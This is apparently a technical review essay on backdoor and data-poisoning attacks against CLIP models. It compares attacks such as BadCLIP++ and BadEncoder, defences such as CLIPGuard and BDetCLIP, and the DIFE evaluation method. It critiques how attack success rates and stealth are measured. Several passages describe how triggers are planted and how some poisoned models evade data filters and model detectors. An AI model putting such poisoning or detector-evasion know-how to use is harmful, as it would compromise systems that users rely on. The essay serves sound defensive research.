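Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested CLIPGuard against seven kinds of attack: BadNets, blended patterns, physical objects, an attack that leaves the labels correct, Liang and colleagues' 2024 patch, TrojanVQA, and misleading words written in the picture, which need no backdoor. CLIPGuard reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to between 1.05% and 6.19%. For Liang and colleagues' patch, the ASR fell from 98.23% to 3.34% on STL-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and from 98.80% to 2.13% on what the tables call ImageNet.

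That second dataset is really Imagenette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, so the reported clean accuracy of 58.60% before the defence is surprisingly low. Liang and colleagues gave the same figure for all thousand classes and a different image encoder. The ASR for the rival defence PAR is 30.40% on both datasets, the same figure Singh and colleagues had published for their own experiment. Some of the comparison figures therefore seem to come from other papers, which makes CLIPGuard's lead over its rivals less certain than it appears in the tables.

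The drop in ASR to about 6% for blended patterns is also puzzling. If a pattern covers the whole photo, painting over a few shapes should leave most of it in place. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

CLIPGuard is slower than BDetCLIP and lowers accuracy more. It took 0.95 seconds per Imagenette photo with the recommended 8 × 8 grid. For the model with Liang and colleagues' backdoor, clean accuracy on STL-10 fell from 88.60% to 81.67%, so CLIPGuard must sometimes paint over parts of harmless photos that the model needs to classify them. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't report how often that happens, or how often CLIPGuard finds the trigger.

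Neither paper tests BadCLIP++. Niu and colleagues wrote theirs almost two years before that attack appeared, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy could have included it. BDetCLIP would probably struggle against it, because BadCLIP++ deliberately centres its triggered photos on the average banana photo, so the formula for $\Omega$ would give them a banana photo's score. CLIPGuard has a better chance, since the trigger is still a patch in one place. CLIPGuard wasn't tested on Bai and colleagues' noise either, and would probably do badly against it, because covering one cell out of 64 removes less than 2% of a trigger spread over the whole photo.

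## How success and stealth are measured, and where the measurements disagree

An attack success rate applies to one way of using a model, usually the one the attack was designed for. In June 2026, Xiang and colleagues took five backdoored CLIP models and changed only how each was used. On several models, the attack went from succeeding almost every time to almost never. They call their method Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation (DIFE), where an interface is a way of using CLIP and the footprint is the part of the model that carries the backdoor.

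### When a test counts

DIFE records a number only if a test meets four conditions:

- the use reads an output of CLIP that is relevant to the backdoor;
- the trigger can enter through the input that the use accepts;
- the use can produce the attacker's target;
- if the result is a change, the test fixes what it is a change from.

Otherwise the entry is "not applicable".

Xiang and colleagues don't always follow their own rule for marking results as not applicable. ToxicTextCLIP and BadTextTower both put the trigger in the text, but for ordinary image classification, the audit lists BadTextTower as not applicable and ToxicTextCLIP with a score of 9.71%. In the COCO searches, where the trigger is a word in the query, the four attacks with image triggers should also be not applicable, but they are listed with changes of exactly zero on every measure. The queries for these models probably didn't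 change, because adding a nonsense word would normally change a ranking of 5,000 pictures at least slightly.

DIFE's baseline depends on the test. In the search tests, DIFE compares the same model with and without the trigger. When CLIP has to pick one picture from a group, DIFE compares the tampered model with a clean one. The model with Liang and colleagues' 2024 backdoor picked the target in 15.6% of the groups, and the clean model in 24.8%. Those pictures came from a clean generator and carried no patch, so the drop presumably shows how fine-tuning changed the model in general, and doesn't measure the trigger's effect.

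### Swapping the encoders

DIFE identifies which encoder carries a backdoor by repeating the same test with different combinations of clean and tampered encoders. The encoders can be combined because all the models started from OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 photos that each combination assigned to the target.

| Attack | Both clean | Only image encoder tampered | Only text encoder tampered | Both tampered |
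|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.88% | 99.98% | 9.88% | 99.98% |
| Carlini and Terzis's attack | 9.91% | 99.99% | 9.94% | 100.00% |
| Liang and colleagues' 2024 patch | 9.92% | 99.93% | 9.94% | 99.94% |

Write $a_{00}$ for the rate with both encoders clean, $a_{10}$ for the rate with only the image encoder tampered, and $a_{11}$ for the rate with both tampered. The image encoder's share of the effect is

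$$\frac{a_{10}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}}$$

For Liang and colleagues' patch, the image encoder's ratio is 0.9001/0.9002, or almost 1. DIFE computes the same ratio for the text encoder, and a third for the effect that requires both encoders together. It classifies an encoder as the carrier if that encoder's ratio is above 0.70 and at least 0.20 higher than the next highest ratio.

The ratios are meaningful only if there is an effect to divide, so DIFE first requires $a_{11}$ and $a_{00}$ to differ by at least 0.05. For ToxicTextCLIP they differed by 0.0004, and all three ratios were 0.5.

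The encoder swaps support Carlini and Terzis's argument that poisoning with varied captions changes the image encoder and not the text encoder. In this replication of their attack, the poisoned text encoder had no measurable effect.

The column for two clean encoders also provides the clean-model control missing from the 2024 paper by Liang and colleagues. Their optimised patch had no visible effect on the clean model, but the test used CIFAR-10, which has only ten easily distinguished classes. The patch might still fool a clean model on some ImageNet photos.

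### Why 10% can mean that nothing happened

Bai and colleagues' backdoor needs both the faint noise and the attacker's prompts, and it leaves both encoders clean, so there is nothing to swap. Xiang and colleagues removed the two components in turn instead:

| | Photos without the trigger | Photos with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 10.19% | 9.98% |
| Attacker's prompts | 10.02% | 100.00% |

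Each figure is the share of photos that the model assigned to the target class. Neither component has any effect alone. The three figures are near 10% because a tenth of CIFAR-10's test photos belong to the target class, not because the attack partly worked.

Let $q$ be the share of test photos that show the target, $h$ the share of those that the model assigns to the target, and $A$ the success rate on all the other photos. The measured rate is then

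$$M=qh+(1-q)A$$

With $q=0.1$ and $h=1$, a trigger that never works has a measured success rate of 10%, and one that works on half of the photos outside the target class has a rate of 55%. On ImageNet, $q$ is 0.001, so the correction hardly matters. The simplest remedy is to leave the target class's own photos out of the test.

A model that guesses among ten classes would also choose the target 10% of the time, but its clean accuracy would be about 10%, compared with 97.92% for this model.

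Liang and colleagues seem to have missed a much larger base rate in BadCLIP++. They trained linear probes on several datasets, including Oxford-IIIT Pet, which has no class for their target "banana". They therefore counted predictions of any class in a related group and called the result "ASR-Proxy". The group is presumably all the dog breeds, since the paper's other target is "dog". Dogs make up 25 of the dataset's 37 breeds, so a classifier that ignored the trigger would score around 68%.

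BadCLIP++ scored 72.91%, which the paper presents as high attack performance. mmPoison, an older attack that had succeeded on only 2.86% of ImageNet photos in zero-shot classification, scored 67.95%. If the proxy is what it appears to be, BadCLIP++ added about five points on this dataset.

Another measure in the same table can't match its definition, which is the share of triggered images that received the most common answer. Photos of house numbers have ten possible answers, one for each digit, so this share must be at least 10%, but the paper reports 5.92% for SSBA. The figure may include only wrong answers.

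### Linear probes that disagree

The published success rates for backdoors with a linear probe are hard to reconcile:

| Attack | ImageNet, 2024 paper | ImageNet, BadCLIP++ paper | CIFAR-10, BadCLIP++ paper | CIFAR-10, DIFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 0.18% | 0.19% | 23.39% | 100.00% |
| BadEncoder | – | 1.38% | 3.98% | 99.96% |
| Liang and colleagues' 2024 patch | 99.14% | 76.00% | 8.06% | 99.92% |

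The gap between 99.14% and 76.00% is the strangest, because both papers have the same lead author and describe the same attack on the same ResNet-50 model. Both report a zero-shot clean accuracy of 58.60% and a zero-shot ASR of 98.81%. Their probes were also about equally accurate on clean images (64.38% and 64.61%).

Liang and colleagues trained the 2024 classifier on 50,000 ImageNet photos. The later classifier may have been trained on different data, which could explain the gap. If the triggered photos form a tight cluster near the boundary between two classes, a small shift in the boundary can relabel many of them at once. Neither paper discusses the gap, so this explanation is an inference.

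BadCLIP++ leads its predecessor by 11.4 points on the newer result, but trails it by 11.7 points if the older result is correct.

The second conflict concerns ordinary patches, which almost never work with an ImageNet probe but always work in DIFE. The image encoder's design doesn't explain the difference, because DIFE uses ViT-B/32, and an ordinary patch succeeded on only 0.05% of images when Liang and colleagues ran their probe on that encoder. Having only ten classes doesn't fully explain it either, since Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test gave rates far below DIFE's.

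The target class probably matters more. DIFE's default target is "airplane", which is a CIFAR-10 class. The attacks in the BadCLIP++ paper targeted "banana", which is not a CIFAR-10 class, so the paper's CIFAR-10 target is presumably "dog". If the probe used the same banana models, there was little reason to expect it to classify patched photos as dogs.

The training data may explain the rest. DIFE's copies of these three attacks had a clean accuracy of 97% to 98% on CIFAR-10, well above the roughly 91% that OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gets without further training, so they had very likely been fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. In that case, training would have pulled real airplane photos and patched photos towards the same short class description, and so towards each other. A classifier trained on the real airplanes would then label the patched photos as airplanes too.

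Poisoned web captions don't have this effect. Bansal and colleagues found that a patched photo can match captions about bananas while its embedding stays far from those of real banana photos. The attack therefore works on zero-shot classification, which compares the photo with text, but fails on a linear probe, which learns where real banana photos lie. This explanation would also answer the question Carlini and Terzis left open, and it fits the two exceptions, since the 2024 patch and BadCLIP++ were both optimised to bring the embeddings of patched photos close to those of real banana photos.

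None of these papers tests the explanation directly, which could be done by running DIFE's probe on a model poisoned with ordinary web captions. DIFE found that backdoors in the image encoder carry over to anything that reuses its embeddings. That holds for the models it tested, but the ImageNet results show that it isn't a general rule.

### Retrieval, with and without the patch

For image-text retrieval, DIFE gives Liang and colleagues' 2024 attack a score of 0.0001. But BadCLIP++ reports that the same attack put the target first for 58.90% of triggered queries on COCO and 98.53% on SBU, another collection of captioned photos. Liang and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model with CleanCLIP on each collection, which should have weakened the attack.

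The most likely explanation is that the patch was present in the BadCLIP++ test and absent from the DIFE test. The BadCLIP++ paper describes triggered samples that retrieve the target. DIFE's definitions allow the trigger to be in either the image or the text, but Xiang and colleagues discuss the low scores as a result about text queries, which can't contain a patch.

The other results for the same model point the same way. Zero-shot classification is a small retrieval task, in which a photo has to find the best of ten captions. If a patched photo picks the airplane caption 99.94% of the time, it should also rank airplane captions highly in a longer list. A score of one in ten thousand is hard to explain if the patch was there. (CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test photos, so 0.0001 could be a single hit, or the chance of finding one particular photo among all of them.)

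In the BadCLIP++ retrieval test, an ordinary patch failed after the CleanCLIP repair, with 0.40% on COCO. That repair removes most ordinary patch backdoors, so the result doesn't show that such patches generally fail in retrieval.

### Stealth to the eye

Papers on these attacks use "stealthy" for several unrelated properties. It can mean that the trigger is hard to see, that the poisoned examples are hard to find in the training data, that inspecting the trained model doesn't reveal the backdoor, or that an input filter doesn't detect triggered images.

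For visibility, the usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. It depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes in the colour values:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Bai and colleagues' noise moves no colour value by more than 4 steps out of 255, so the MSE is at most 16 and the PSNR can't fall below

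$$10\log_{10}\frac{65{,}025}{16}\approx 36.1\text{ dB}$$

Bai and colleagues report an average of 40.49 dB, which is consistent with this floor. It corresponds to an MSE of about 5.8, or a typical change of 2.4 steps, so much of the noise stays well inside the limit.

PSNR is a poor guide when triggers differ in kind. These figures follow from the formula for a photo 224 pixels wide and high:

| Change to the photo | PSNR |
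|---|---|
| Every colour value moves by 4 steps | 36.1 dB |
| A 16 × 16 patch changes the values beneath it by 100 steps | 31.1 dB |
| Every colour value moves by 12 steps | 26.5 dB |

By this measure a plainly visible patch is less noticeable than noise of 12 steps, because it leaves 99.5% of the photo alone.

SSIM, the similarity index in InverTune's loss, compares small windows of the two images. For a window $u$ of the original and the matching window $v$ of the altered photo, it is

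$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v)=\frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v+C_1)(2\sigma_{uv}+C_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+C_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{uv}$ is the covariance between the two windows. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all windows.

Averaging again favours patches. With the common 11 × 11 pixel window, only about 1.3% of the windows touch a 16 × 16 patch. Even if all those windows scored zero, the photo would still score 0.987.

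The BadCLIP++ paper rates visual stealth with ticks and crosses. Its own black-and-white patch gets a tick, while INACTIVE gets a cross, although elsewhere in the paper Liang and colleagues describe that attack's changes as imperceptible. Asking people to pick out the altered photos, as Xu and colleagues did for UnivIntruder, is better evidence of stealth than the ratings or the formulas.

### Stealth in the training data

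A filter for training data has a detection rate, the share of poisoned pairs that it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of clean pairs that it flags. Neither rate is informative alone, since a filter that flags every pair detects all the poisoned ones.

The filter that uses a language model to find mismatches detected 58.21% of BadCLIP++'s poisoned pairs and wrongly flagged 29.43% of clean pairs. At those rates, a defender cleaning all 500,000 pairs would remove 873 of the 1,500 poisoned ones along with about 147,000 clean ones. The remaining 627 poisoned pairs are twice as many as Carlini and Terzis needed for an ASR of around 50%.

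PSBD, a filter that measures how much a model's prediction shifts under random disturbances, flagged 94.20% of the pairs poisoned with an ordinary patch but only 0.30% of those from BadCLIP++. The false-positive rate was about 50% in both cases. Liang and colleagues had set the threshold at the median score of a validation set, so the filter was bound to flag about half of the clean pairs, whatever the attack. The high false-positive rate is therefore not further evidence of stealth, although they treat it as such.

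The filter's results contradict their conclusion that the poisoned pairs are "indistinguishable" from clean ones. If they were indistinguishable, a filter that flags half of the clean pairs would also flag about half of the poisoned pairs, but it flagged only 0.30%. Nearly all of the poisoned pairs scored on the other side of the median because their predictions are unusually stable. A defender who reversed the test would catch 99.7% of the poison, but would also lose half of the clean data.

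### Stealth in the finished model

The BadCLIP++ paper also tests three detectors that inspect a finished model: DECREE; MM-BD, which looks for a class with an abnormally large margin; and SEER, which searches for a trigger and its target text together. The next table lists their detection rates beside the DECREE scores that Liang and colleagues published in 2024, where a score below 0.1 counted as a sign of a backdoor.

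| Model | DECREE score, 2024 | DECREE, 2026 | MM-BD, 2026 | SEER, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.167 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Blended pattern | 0.048 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| BadEncoder | 0.054 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| TrojanVQA | 0.017 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Liang and colleagues' 2024 patch | 0.136 | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| BadCLIP++ | – | 10% | 30% | 20% |

The attacks rank differently in the two DECREE columns. In 2024, DECREE flagged TrojanVQA, which had the most suspicious score, and BadEncoder, which was well below the threshold, but missed the optimised patch. In 2026, it detected the optimised patch more often than BadEncoder. The later test set its threshold from clean models instead of using the fixed value of 0.1, which may explain part of the difference.

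All the detection rates are multiples of ten, which suggests ten models per attack. If so, MM-BD flagged three BadCLIP++ models and one clean model. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, so the attacks could easily rank differently if the test were repeated. But BadCLIP++ has the lowest or joint-lowest rate in every column, which is better evidence than any single rate.

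A detector can also flag a backdoor that barely works. SEER detected every model backdoored with VLTrojan, although the attack's zero-shot ASR was 2.69%. A low detection rate is most worrying when the attack also succeeds, so detection and attack success rates should be reported together.

### Stealth at the moment of use

AUROC is also the usual summary for filters that check each incoming image, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the score separates clean from triggered images well but ranks them in the wrong order, so reversing it would give nearly 1.

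The BadCLIP++ appendix uses a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged images that carry the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered images that the filter flags. A perfect filter has an AUPR of 100%, and random guessing has an AUPR equal to the share of triggered images in the test, which is 30% here.

| Attack | STRIP | BDetCLIP | DeDe |
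|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 36.73% | 18.01% | 81.28% |
| Liang and colleagues' 2024 patch | 52.38% | 17.62% | 75.20% |
| BadCLIP++ | 19.85% | 17.41% | 26.20% |

According to the table's caption, lower values mean better detection, the opposite of the usual reading. By that rule, BadCLIP++ would be the easiest of the three attacks to detect, yet Liang and colleagues conclude that it is the hardest.

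The likely cause is that the filters' scores run in different directions. DeDe treats high scores as suspicious, while STRIP and BDetCLIP treat low scores as suspicious. If the calculation used the raw scores, a good result would be high for DeDe and low for the other two. There is a lower limit to check this against. When a share $\pi$ of the images carries the trigger and every one of them ranks below every clean image, the AUPR is

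$$1+\frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

For $\pi=0.3$ this lower limit is 16.8%. BDetCLIP's 17.41% for BadCLIP++ is almost that low, so its scores would separate triggered images from clean ones nearly perfectly, but with the clean images rated as more suspicious.

That would overturn the paper's conclusion for this filter, and also the expectation that BDetCLIP should struggle when triggered photos are mixed with photos of real bananas. But it is too early to accept near-perfect separation without checking the raw scores, which would settle the question. The paper's ROC curves for BadCLIP++ reportedly lie near the diagonal, which means the filter does no better than guessing, and Niu and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.694 for the 2024 patch.

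### What a sound report should include

Most of these disputes would be easier to resolve if papers published a few more numbers. The component-removal table for Bai and colleagues' attack is a good template for any trigger. It covers a clean and a tampered model, each with and without the trigger, so it includes both the base rate and the clean-model control. For a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, the clean model should ideally be fine-tuned the same way without the poisoned data. Otherwise a general change in the model can look like an effect of the trigger, as in DIFE's picture-selection test.

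Repeated training runs are also necessary, because testing more images doesn't measure how much the result varies between runs. Xiang and colleagues trained their main attacks with three random seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.12 percentage points. This is only partly reassuring, because these attacks succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, which left little room for variation. Repeated runs are more important for attacks that succeed about 50% of the time or use close to the smallest workable number of poisoned images.

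Three runs with one target also don't show how well the attack works with another. Lin and colleagues' success rates ranged from below 50% to above 90% depending on the target class, and most of the figures in the two BadCLIP papers are for the banana class. A report should give the spread of success rates over several targets chosen in advance, including some that look nothing like the test images.

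Finally, a report should list every use the model is meant for, along with the input that carries the trigger and the data used to train any new classifier. DIFE's distinction between "not applicable" and "not yet tested" is worth copying, because an untested image search may well be vulnerable, and a blank or a zero in a table would hide that.
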